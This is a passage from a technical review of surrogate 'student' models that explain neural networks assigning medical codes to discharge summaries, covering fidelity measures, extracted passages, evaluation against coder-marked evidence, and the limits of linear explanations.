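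A network could have such errors, but it would then be strangely bad at the easiest part of the task. These equations are exact only if all the models are fitted and scored on the same data, and a small test set could account for some of the discrepancy. More likely, the student was not the best linear copy of the network on the scoring data. Eshbaugh is right that agreement with a network differs from accuracy on the task, but the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is weak evidence of how much they differ in practice.

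Wood-Doughty and colleagues report no R², but their Kendall coefficients allow a rough estimate. Under the same bivariate normal assumption as before, the squared correlation between student and network is 0.67 for DR-CAML, 0.57 for HAN and 0.73 for TransICD. After a suitable change of scale, the students would then leave roughly 27% to 43% of the variation in the networks' outputs unexplained. If the coefficients pool all codes, some of the explained variation is only the difference between common and rare codes.

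Eshbaugh also measured how agreement changes on unfamiliar data, using models trained on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The student's root mean squared error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range. In the top tenth it was 0.086 smaller, because the network's predictions had become much worse. The student can therefore predict better or worse than the network at the same linearity score.

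The medical students' scores all come from intensive-care patients at one hospital. A hospital with other kinds of patients would need to remeasure the agreement on its own summaries. This requires only the network's outputs, not human coding.

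## From coefficients to an explanation of one document

The students predict the logarithm of a probability, so each occurrence of a word with coefficient w multiplies the predicted probability by e^w. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the probability, −0.69 halves it, and 0.1 raises it by about 11%. For a student fitted to log-odds, e^w multiplies the odds instead.

A word multiplies a code's probability by the same factor whatever the starting probability. A word that doubles the probability may raise it from 0.4 to 0.8 for one summary and from 0.001 to 0.002 for another, where the code is still very unlikely.

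Sorting a code's words by coefficient gives the global explanation. This order reflects the effect of one occurrence, which can differ a lot from a word's importance across all documents. Suppose "bronchoscopy" has a coefficient of 1.2 and occurs once in 1% of summaries, while "cough" has a coefficient of 0.2 and occurs once in 40%. "Bronchoscopy" ranks higher but adds only 0.012 to the average prediction, while "cough" adds 0.08, so it helps to print each word's average contribution beside its coefficient. A word's absence from the list is weaker evidence than its presence, since the lasso may have kept a correlated word in its place.

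Wood-Doughty and colleagues count these global weights among the method's main benefits, but neither version of their paper includes a ranked word list for any code. All their examples are passages from single documents.

### Working through one document

A single prediction can be explained by multiplying each word's count by its coefficient and adding the results to the constant b. Here is an invented summary and an invented student for pneumonia, with b = −5.0. A document containing none of the student's words would get a probability of e^−5, or about 0.0067.

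| Word | Count | Coefficient | Contribution | Multiplies the probability by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 14.9 |
| infiltrate | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| antibiotics | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| cough | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| fracture | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The contributions add up to 3.9, so the predicted logarithm is −1.1 and the probability is 0.33.

This breakdown accounts exactly for the student's prediction, but the reader wants to understand the network's. If the network gave the same summary a probability of 0.90, the log-probability is −0.11, which differs from the student's prediction by 0.99. That gap is larger than the contribution of any word except "pneumonia", so the breakdown should show it in its own row.

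The constant can also mislead, because it describes a document with none of the student's words, and such a document may not exist. The formula for b given earlier allows a different breakdown of the same prediction:

prediction = t̄ + w₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + w₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + …

A centered version of the explanation starts from the code's average log-probability, t̄, and adds each word's coefficient times the difference between its count and its average count. If summaries mention "antibiotics" 1.5 times on average, two mentions contribute 0.15 instead of 0.6. Words missing from the document can also contribute. This version is more informative for words that occur in nearly every summary.

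### Cutting out a passage

Wood-Doughty and colleagues show the reader a passage from the summary instead of a table of contributions. They took the format from Mullenbach and colleagues, who chose runs of four words to imitate what a human reader would pick out. For a student, the program averages the coefficients in each run of four consecutive words, takes the run with the highest average, and adds five words on each side for context. For DR-CAML, it does the same with attention weights.

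Suppose the invented summary contains the phrase "infiltrate consistent with pneumonia", and "consistent" and "with" have coefficients of zero. The phrase's average coefficient is (0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0.9)/4 = 0.375, which we assume is the highest in the document. These four words contribute 1.5 to the prediction, about a third of the positive total of 4.3. The passage leaves out the other two mentions of "pneumonia" and the word "fracture", which lowered the probability.

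In a real summary the share can be much smaller, since a 14-word passage covers less than 1% of the average training summary. The selection also does not account for repetition. A word with a coefficient of 0.2 that occurs 15 times adds 3.0 to the prediction, while a word with a coefficient of 0.9 that occurs once adds 0.9. If neither has other influential words nearby, the passage will feature the second word, even though it adds less to the prediction.

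Because the L1 penalty sets most coefficients to zero, the run with the highest average often contains only one word with a nonzero coefficient. Several overlapping runs that contain this word then have the same average, and the program chooses among them arbitrarily. The method also returns a passage regardless of the prediction. If a code's student has no nonzero coefficients, every run in the document has an average of zero, and the chosen passage is meaningless.

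### The published examples

For code 934.1, "Foreign body in main bronchus", DR-CAML and its student select almost the same passage, which describes a bronchoscopy that found a large mucus plug in the left lung. The format always puts five words on each side of the four words the program selected, so the selected words must be "large mucus plug on" for DR-CAML and "showing large mucus plug" for its student. The HAN student's passage looks similar because of the shared context, but its four central words are "line placed bronchoscopy performed", so its coefficients gave more weight to the procedure than to the finding.

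Wood-Doughty and colleagues also reran the two other examples that Mullenbach and colleagues had published, and the DR-CAML student again selected the same passage as the network or one shifted by a word. The passage for 428.20, systolic heart failure, reads "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". "Ef" is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Its value is missing because the preprocessing deletes every token without a letter, so neither the network nor the student receives the number a doctor would look for first.

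They then picked out cases where the two passages differ most. For 296.20, a single episode of major depression, DR-CAML's passage mentions an overdose, a suicide attempt and depression. The student's passage is centred on "were evaluated by psychiatry". It is reasonable for a student to give "psychiatry" a large weight for this code, but the word would fit many other psychiatric diagnoses equally well.

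For 592.0 (kidney stones), both passages are poor. DR-CAML selects an instruction to call the office if symptoms develop, and the student selects part of a list of other conditions, including asthma, irritable bowel syndrome and osteoporosis. For 455.0 (internal haemorrhoids), the student's passage is better because it names haemorrhoids, while DR-CAML's describes a colonoscopy that found nothing.

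Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't report how often the passages overlap across all the documents they examined. That number would be easy to compute and more useful than a handful of examples, half of them selected for disagreement.

### The plausibility test

In the original test of these passages, Mullenbach and colleagues took 100 codes predicted for test summaries and showed a physician a passage from each of four methods, without naming the methods. The physician marked every passage that adequately explained the code, and marked CAML's passage for 46 of the 100 codes.

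A simple search for the words most similar to the code's official description passed 48 times, even without using the network. The search had an advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no run of words resembled the description, which happens for about 12% of pairs of summary and code.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to add their student models to this comparison, but the surviving records didn't include which method had produced each passage, and the physician had judged the four passages side by side. They therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the physician would have approved a passage. They dropped one code because its passages could have come from any of three summaries, which left 99 codes with four rated passages each.

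The classifier predicted the physician's verdict correctly in 67.2% of cases when one passage was held out at a time, and in 60.6% when all four passages for a document were held out together. The reported share of approved passages was 45%, so rejecting every passage would have been right about 55% of the time.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues then trained the classifier on all the ratings and applied it to newly extracted passages. The table shows how many passages it approved for each method, next to the physician's counts. To compute the intervals, they treated each of the classifier's probabilities as the chance of approval and drew 1,000 sets of verdicts. "Best" is the share of these sets in which a method came first.

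| Method | Physician, of 100 | Preprint, of 99 | Published, of 99 | Published 95% interval | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description search | 48 | 38 | 38 | 32–51 | 13% |
| CAML | 46 | 44 | 44 | 33–52 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 35 | 35 | 31–49 | 7% |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | – | 42 | 33–52 | 14% |
| DR-CAML | – | 48 | 48 | 34–53 | 22% |
| DR-CAML student | – | 65 | 52 | 34–54 | 19% |
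| HAN student | – | – | 47 | 33–52 | 10% |

In the preprint, Wood-Doughty and colleagues reported the student's lead of 65 to 48 as significant (p < 0.01) on McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the documents where their verdicts differ. But that test treats the classifier's verdicts as if they were the physician's. It accounts for the small number of documents, but not for the classifier being wrong a third of the time.

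The published version reduces the lead to 52 against 48 and drops the claim of significance. The intervals overlap almost completely, and DR-CAML ranks first in slightly more samples than its student. Wood-Doughty and colleagues now conclude only that the student's passages are at least comparably plausible. They don't explain why the student's score fell by 13. The scores of the other four methods in the preprint are unchanged, so the most likely cause is a change in the student's passages.

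Even that conclusion is too strong, because the classifier can't tell whether a passage fits the code. It is a logistic regression whose inputs are two lists of 200 numbers, one representing the passage (s) and one representing the code's description (t). Its score is

log-odds of approval = c + a·s + d·t

where a and d are lists of learned weights and c is a constant. For two passages offered for the same code, the term d·t is identical and cancels out, leaving a·(s₁ − s₂). The classifier therefore ranks any two passages in the same order for every code. If it scores a passage about asthma above one about chest pain, it does so whether the code is for asthma, chest pain or a broken hip.

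For kidney stones, the classifier gave 0.46 to the student's list of unrelated conditions and 0.30 to DR-CAML's advice to call the office. The cutoff for approval was 0.45, according to a table caption, so the list counted as a plausible explanation of kidney stones, which it never mentions. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, a list of bowel, bile-duct and kidney procedures got 0.57, slightly more than the 0.55 for passages that describe treatment of the aneurysm. The passage about the mucus plug, which the physician had rated highly informative when CAML selected it, got 0.38 and would have failed.

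The experiment therefore shows very little about whether doctors would find the students' passages convincing. Some of the passages plainly make sense, but a reader can see that without trusting the classifier.

### Evidence marked by professional coders

Later researchers have mostly compared explanations with evidence that people marked in the text. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public dataset of this kind for medical coding. Professional coders read the records of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, assigned codes and highlighted the words that justified each one. The highlighted spans average about two words. The coders marked enough evidence to support each code, as they would at work. For 52 of the stays, a separate team that codes doctors' fees tried to mark all the evidence.

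Two professional coders working independently had agreement scores of 0.53 on the hospital records and 0.24 on the doctors' fees, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they discussed their differences, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Much of the initial disagreement came from marking the same evidence in different places. The initial disagreement is another reason to be careful with the 2018 ratings, which came from one physician.

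Cheng and colleagues use F1 to score the overlap between an explanation's words and the highlighted ones. CAML's attention weights scored 21.4 out of 100 on average, but the result varied greatly between three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. EffectiveCAN, a newer convolutional network, scored 36.2, which rose to 43.0 after additional training on the highlighted evidence.

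One could run the same test on the students without retraining them, because Cheng and colleagues drew their records from the test set that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used. The passage format would need to change, though, because a 14-word passage that contains a whole two-word span has a precision of only 1/7 and an F1 of 25. The passage's central four words could score 67. Another option is to ignore the passages and select every word whose coefficient exceeds a cutoff.

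Cheng and colleagues also report scores that ignore where a word occurs. These would be a fairer test of a student, which gives "hypertension" the same coefficient everywhere in the document and so cannot score the mention that a coder highlighted above the others.

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) improved explanations without training on highlighted evidence. They made the network less sensitive to small disturbances in its input and introduced AttInGrad, a method that multiplies each word's attention weight by a measure of how strongly the word affects the output. With both changes, the explanations matched or beat those from a network trained on the evidence. Unlike a student's coefficients, AttInGrad's scores come from the network's own calculations, so the method needs access to the network's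 parameters.

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined these networks more closely. The best one picked out at least one correct token (a word or part of a word) in about 80% of cases. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that roughly half of the explanations with no correct tokens still had the same meaning as the highlighted evidence.

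The networks also selected drugs and related conditions, such as "acyclovir" for shingles and "anxiety" for depression. Beckh and colleagues argue that a drug shouldn't be the main justification for a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. But when the aim is to explain the network, "acyclovir" may be the right answer.

Different methods can also explain the same model differently. The GDELT Project's *Proxy Model Explanations for Time Series RNNs* describes how researchers at Northwestern and Johns Hopkins trained a proxy to explain networks that forecast political events. They found that existing methods gave conflicting explanations.

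MDACE has weaknesses as a test. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, point out that MDACE's coders worked largely from scratch and often chose different codes from those in MIMIC-III. On the new codes, the share of PLM-ICD's top eight predictions that were correct fell from 78% to 55%. Li, Schlegel and colleagues built a second dataset from 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, with 36 highlighted spans per document versus 14 in MDACE.

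On this dataset, Li and colleagues compared attention weights with passages selected by language models. Gemini 2 Flash, a Google model since superseded, scored 30.1 on exact word overlap, while the attention weights of CAML, PLM-ICD and a third network scored between 3.1 and 5.0. Part of this gap arises because the attention method selected 200 words, apparently for each code, while the annotators highlighted about 13 per code. Even a selection that included all 13 would score only about 12.

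The language model's task was also easier because it received the code and searched for supporting text, much like the description search in 2018. Its passages therefore explain why a code suits the patient, not why a particular network assigned it.

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing the text and running the networks again, either keeping only the selected words or deleting them. With only the 200 words it attended to most, PLM-ICD lost 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full list. In several of the tests, deleting the selected words hurt PLM-ICD's performance less than that of the other networks. The words may not have been important, or the rest of the summary may have repeated the same information, as discharge summaries often do.

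Researchers have since used human-marked evidence to evaluate systems built on large language models. *Code Like Humans* uses MDACE to evaluate a group of language-model agents that assign codes. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) uses GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to pair the evidence a system predicts with the evidence coders marked. A longer phrase counts as a match if it clearly refers to the same finding, which avoids penalising differences in wording. Each phrase can match only once.

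## What a weighted sum of words cannot represent

A student gives a word the same coefficient in every summary, whatever words surround it. For the phrase "no pneumonia", it can only add the coefficient for "no" to the coefficient for "pneumonia". A neural network can take the surrounding words into account. DR-CAML, for example, processes short stretches of text, so it can learn that "no" cancels "pneumonia" in that phrase.

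### One word cancelling another

Suppose a network outputs a score of 4 when a document contains "pneumonia" without "no", and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear fit is

prediction = 1 + 2 · pneumonia − 2 · no

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Document contains | Network | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 1 |
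| Only "no" | 0 | −1 |
| Only "pneumonia" | 4 | 3 |
| Both words | 0 | 1 |

Every prediction is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The network's outputs have a variance of 3, so R² is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

In the network, "no" lowers the score by 4 if the document mentions pneumonia and has no effect otherwise. The linear model's coefficient of −2 is the average of these two effects, so it is wrong for both kinds of document. For a patient with a broken leg, the breakdown of the prediction would list "no" as evidence against pneumonia even if the document never mentions pneumonia.

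The coefficients also depend on the mix of documents. If a share p of documents contains "pneumonia", a share q contains "no", and the two words occur independently, the best coefficients are 4(1 − q) for "pneumonia" and −4p for "no". Discharge summaries often contain phrases like "no acute distress", so q might be 0.9. With p at 0.1, the coefficients shrink to 0.4 and −0.4, and R² falls to 0.18. Two hospitals with different writing habits could therefore get different explanations of the same network.

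Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on another. Adding the product of the two inputs makes the fit exact:

prediction = 4 · pneumonia − 4 · (pneumonia × no)

### Word order

The product only records that both words occur somewhere in the document. "No fever, confirmed pneumonia" and "no pneumonia, confirmed fever" have identical word counts, so any model that uses only word counts, however complicated, must make the same prediction for both. If the network gives them scores of 4 and 0, and they are equally common, the best prediction is 2.

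A student can therefore fail because it adds up separate effects or because its input leaves out word order. To find out which matters more, one could train a flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, to predict the network's outputs from the same word counts. The difference between its error and the linear student's error on new documents would show roughly how much error comes from adding up separate effects. The remaining error would come from word order and from having too few documents. Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't report this comparison, so nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the student models' errors on the medical data.

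### Repeated words

Suppose a network gives a score of 0 to summaries that never mention pneumonia and 3 to all others. If zero, one, two and three mentions are equally common, the best straight line is 0.9 + 0.9 · count, with an R² of 0.60. For a summary with ten mentions, this line predicts 9.9, while the network still outputs 3. Recording only whether the word is present would fix this example, but it would misrepresent a network whose score rises only at the third mention.

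Networks that use attention are especially likely to level off in this way. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot equal a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors. If a text consists of one word repeated, those vectors are identical, so their average is the same whether the word occurs once or ten times, while a sum of word weights would change with each repetition.

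The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position. With them, a transformer could in theory match a weighted sum of words, but Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of reasonable size could do so. They trained ordinary transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an exactly linear rule for ten words, then tested them on texts that repeated the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions. Simpler networks without attention learned the linear rule well. The three medical networks also use attention, so their outputs may also change little when a word is repeated, although only TransICD is a transformer.

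Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which has two numbers for each word. The value v is the score the word would produce on its own, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

score = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = e^s(tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^s(tⱼ)

SLALOM can handle simple negation. If "pneumonia" has a value of 4 and an importance of 5, "no" has a value of 0 and an importance of 10, and "confirmed" has 0 for both, "confirmed pneumonia" scores 3.97 and "no pneumonia" scores 0.03. When Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the transformer's new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. But like a weighted sum, SLALOM ignores word order, so a single "no" would cancel every finding in the document.

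### Curves, pairs and trees

A richer student can copy more of the network's behaviour but is harder to read. Wood-Doughty and colleagues call this the fundamental trade-off in choosing a student.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, replaced each coefficient with a curve. Their student predicts

h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

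where the fit learns the shape of each h from the network's outputs. A curve for "pneumonia" could rise by 3 at the first mention and then stay flat, which solves the example with repeated words. It does nothing for the negation example, because an input that is either 0 or 1 has only two points, and a straight line already passes through both. Most vocabulary words occur once or not at all in a given summary, so curves have less to offer for text than for measurements such as age or blood pressure.

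When a network contains interactions, the curves include any part of them that can be expressed as the effect of a single input. Tan and colleagues showed this with networks trained on artificial formulas. One formula included the product of two inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The product averages to zero over either input when the other is held fixed, so it did not change either curve. Another interaction that did not average out bent the curve of one of its inputs upwards, and a reader would have mistaken that bend for the input's own effect. With curves built from small decision trees, the student's typical error in copying the network was 0.08 for a formula without interactions and 0.35 for the formula with them.

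The journal version, *Considerations when learning additive explanations for black-box models* (2023), compares more kinds of student model. Tan and colleagues scored the students against the true outcomes, so the table shows accuracy, not agreement with the network.

| Model | Bike rentals (error) | Loan risk (error) | Pneumonia risk (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear student | 1.39 | 3.45 | 82.1 |
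| Curves | 0.98 | 2.35 | 82.2 |
| Curves and pairs of inputs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 82.2 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 79.4 |
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 82.2 |

For bike rentals, interactions between pairs of inputs matter a great deal, probably because rush hour occurs only on working days. For pneumonia risk, the linear student does as well as the network, and the tree does worse than either. The benefit of a richer student therefore varies by task, and one has to measure it for each network.

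A decision tree can represent the negation example exactly by checking whether "pneumonia" is present and, if it is, whether "no" is also present. But trees are bad at adding up evidence. If 20 words each shift the score by a different amount, a tree needs a separate endpoint for every combination of words, or 2²⁰ (about a million) endpoints.

Tan and colleagues also asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to explain the bike-rental network, each using one of these students. Three quarters of those who saw five curves noticed the morning and afternoon peaks in demand, but nobody who saw a four-level tree did. The tree that matched the curves' accuracy had 64 endpoints and was too large to read even on a screen. The people who saw a linear student with two inputs finished fastest, and five of the six correctly calculated the effect of a change in temperature. All six also concluded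 that demand rises throughout the day. They had read the student correctly, but a straight line can't represent the peaks. The groups were small, some with only six or seven people.

A linear model can be inaccurate even close to a single example. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) built local explanations from hinge functions, which are flat up to a certain value and sloped beyond it, and from products of these functions. On five small datasets, the average error of these explanations was 65% lower than LIME's. Part of that gain came from a better way of choosing artificial examples. The error was 32% lower than that of a method that chose its examples in the same way but fitted a linear model.

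### An audit of 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) compared shorter and longer surrogates on clinical data. They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, covering four model types and two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. Each model had 25 inputs. They then made three copies of each model and planted a flaw in every copy, giving 32 models including the originals.

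An analyst's surrogate had 42 terms, fitted by least squares. Liu and Yang call it additive, although two of the terms are interactions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the other surrogates after querying the models, without seeing their parameters. These surrogates could include linear terms, hinge functions and products of two inputs. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products. The table shows the mean R² for the models' log-odds.

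| Type of model | 42 terms | Language model's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Curves with some pairs | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| All 32 models | 0.959 | 0.976 |

The neural networks were the hardest to copy, although Liu and Yang had expected the trees to be. Tripling the number of terms reduced the average error in log-odds for the networks only from 0.302 to 0.269, so the surrogate's odds were still typically wrong by a factor of about 1.3.

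A surrogate can also miss a serious interaction and still have a high R². One planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for women who had lost half of their field of vision, about 8% of patients. That shift has a variance of only 0.07. If the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a surrogate that missed the flaw completely could still have an R² of 0.97. A linear surrogate would spread the flaw over the coefficients for sex and vision loss, and neither coefficient would look suspicious.

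GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model where Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest effect they reversed. A script written to look for these types of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's prompt named the same types, so the test doesn't show how well a language model would find a flaw that nobody had thought of.

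It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports against the models, and 655 (60%) failed. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang later found that 412 of the failed reports described real effects smaller than that, and another 79 described behaviour that held for at least 5% of patients. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, matched nothing they could find.

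The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which helps a reader who has to sort through the rest. But 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws also listed problems, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those runs.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. The relationships in an accurate explanation therefore aren't necessarily medical discoveries.

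### Essay scores from 61 measurements

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six DeBERTa transformers to score school essays, with one for expression and one for writing conventions on each of three tasks. They then tried to predict the transformers' scores using student models. The inputs to these models were not individual words but 61 measurements of each essay, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and punctuation errors.

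| Student | Inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, groups chosen by theory | 6 averages | 0.33–0.57 |
| Linear, clusters of correlated measurements | 3–10 averages | 0.26–0.55 |
| Linear, factor analysis | Up to 8 factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 measurements | 0.81–0.95 |

Hemenway and Wolfe tested the random forests on new essays and the linear models on the essays used to fit them, so a fair test would probably show an even larger gap. But the linear models received at most ten summaries, while the forests received all 61 measurements, so the table doesn't show that linear models fail. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forests did better because of curved relationships, interactions or the information lost in averaging. A linear regression on all 61 measurements would help answer this, but they don't report one.

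A forest of 100 trees with up to 1,024 endpoints each is too large to read, so Hemenway and Wolfe explained the forests with SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. This brings back the problem of describing interactions with a sum. In the negation example, SHAP gives "no" a contribution of −1.5 when both words are present and −0.5 when "no" occurs alone. These numbers reflect the context better than a fixed coefficient, but deleting "no" from the document where it occurs alone wouldn't change the network's output.

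The choice of measurements also limited the explanation. A measure of how well sentences connect ranked first for all six transformers, including those that scored conventions, while measures of grammar and punctuation ranked low. The conventions transformers may rely little on grammar, or the measurements may capture it badly, since Hemenway and Wolfe had only rough rules for detecting errors. A student model can't assign weight to a feature missing from its inputs.

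### Phrases as inputs

Richer students become unwieldy with a large vocabulary and thousands of codes. The stroke models' 25 inputs form 300 pairs, while 50,000 words form 1.25 billion pairs for each code. Even at 128 terms per code, the full list of codes would need 1.1 million terms. Forests as large as those in the essay study would have up to 914 million endpoints, about twice the number of coefficients in the linear students before the L1 penalty removes any. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that models with fewer features and interactions are generally easier to inspect.

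Adding phrases to the inputs is simpler and keeps the student linear. With a coefficient of 4 for "pneumonia" and −4 for "no pneumonia", the student correctly scores both "no fever, confirmed pneumonia" and "no pneumonia, confirmed fever". Phrases would also help with words such as "failure", which indicates different codes after "heart", "kidney" and "respiratory". A reader can understand a phrase's coefficient as easily as a word's.

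The training summaries contain about 71 million words, so they contain at most about 71 million different two-word phrases. Most of these will be very rare, and an analyst could keep only those that occur in at least 50 summaries. Adding these phrases would give the lasso more overlapping inputs, such as "heart", "failure" and "heart failure", so its selections would become less stable.

Two-word phrases do not capture the negation of pneumonia in "no evidence of pneumonia" or "no fever, cough or pneumonia". A program could instead mark every finding between a negation and the end of the clause, so that affirmed and negated pneumonia become separate inputs. Such rules also make mistakes, such as marking pneumonia as negated in "no change in the pneumonia", which means that the patient still has it.

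Some interacting words are far apart, such as a drug in one paragraph and a test result in another. An analyst could search for these pairs among the words the student already uses for a code. With 200 words, there are only 19,900 pairs to test. The search could miss pairs whose effects cancel out on average, because the lasso may have dropped both words.

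## Why matching outputs does not establish the network's reasons

Calling a surrogate model faithful can mean that it gives the same outputs as the network, that its outputs change the same way when the input changes, or that it computes its outputs the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, call these prediction, attribution and mechanistic fidelity. Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured only prediction fidelity, which is common practice. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 publications that evaluate surrogates by comparing outputs.

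A linear student cannot have mechanistic fidelity, because it only adds up word weights, while the network computes with filters and attention. Even a neural student can work differently from its teacher. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers, on continuing a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. GPT-2 has an early component that detects repeated items. DistilGPT2 had no equivalent and relied more heavily on fewer components. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training term that aligns the internal parts of student and teacher, but a linear student has no such parts to align.

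Attribution fidelity is a realistic goal, but it can be much lower than prediction fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues studied when an open language model can explain a closed one. They put 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages to eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and recorded each model's log-odds for its answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. The median squared Pearson correlation (r²) between pairs of models was 0.718 for the original log-odds and 0.451 for the changes. When they deleted single words, agreement on the changes fell to 0.168. Across seven versions of the test, models agreed more closely on outputs than on changes in 360 of 385 comparisons.

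Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will have correlated log-odds, even if different questions are clear-cut for each model. The medians for answers and changes were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 among the others. Pooling codes has the same effect, so agreement should be measured within each code.

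These language models' scores show that checking whether outputs agree can't replace testing how the models respond to changes. But nobody had trained the models to copy one another, so the scores don't predict how well a linear student would do.

In one example, the code for a foreign body in the bronchus, Wood-Doughty and colleagues go further and write that the student appears faithful in how it makes its prediction, because it selects nearly the same passage as DR-CAML's attention weights. But attention is a doubtful standard. In Chlenski and colleagues' tests, attention was very similar across models (median r² of 0.904), yet one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how another responded to deletions. DR-CAML's weights may be more informative because it applies attention just before the output, but a matching passage still doesn't show what either model would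 do if the words changed.

### Words that stand in for each other

A classifier could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills or by the savanna and river behind them. Rizzo and colleagues use this example to show that a model can reach the same output for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar performance can have noticeably different explanations, and that the random starting weights tend to cause the largest differences.

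A sparse linear student can match a network's scores using a word that the network ignores. Suppose half of the training summaries contain "intubated" once and "ventilator" twice, and the other half contain neither. The network scores a code 3 when "intubated" appears and 0 otherwise, regardless of "ventilator". A student could match these scores with a coefficient of 3 for "intubated" or 1.5 for "ventilator". The L1 penalty is half as large for "ventilator", so the fitted student uses that word.

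| Summary contains | Network | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 3 | 3 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Only "intubated" | 3 | 0 |
| Only "ventilator", twice | 0 | 3 |

The outputs differ only when a summary contains one of the two words without the other. If that happens in 20 of 1,000 test summaries, ten with each word alone, R² is still 0.92, even though the only word the student uses is the wrong one. At a hospital where it happens in 200 of 1,000, R² falls to 0.20.

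The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Race mattered in the linear model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and possibly doesn't depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Race could then have mattered in the linear model because it was correlated with non-linear effects that the model could not fit.

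Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can omit a feature the model relies on, because correlated features can replace it in the explanation.

### When the documents change

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, produced this failure on purpose. Their teachers were image classifiers, and the students learned to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each training image, always using the same digit for the same kind of bird. In the test images, they chose the digits at random. The table shows the percentage accuracy of students trained only to match their teacher's outputs, where guessing would score 20%.

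| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half | Student, digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97–98 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet101 | 98 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

The teachers' outputs depended on the birds and almost not at all on the digits. To find which parts of an image affected the students' outputs, Chormai and colleagues divided each image into 16 squares, altered one square at a time and measured the change in output. Students trained with digits on every image depended mainly on the corner with the digit. In the worst case, squares with more effect on the teacher's output tended to have less effect on the student's.

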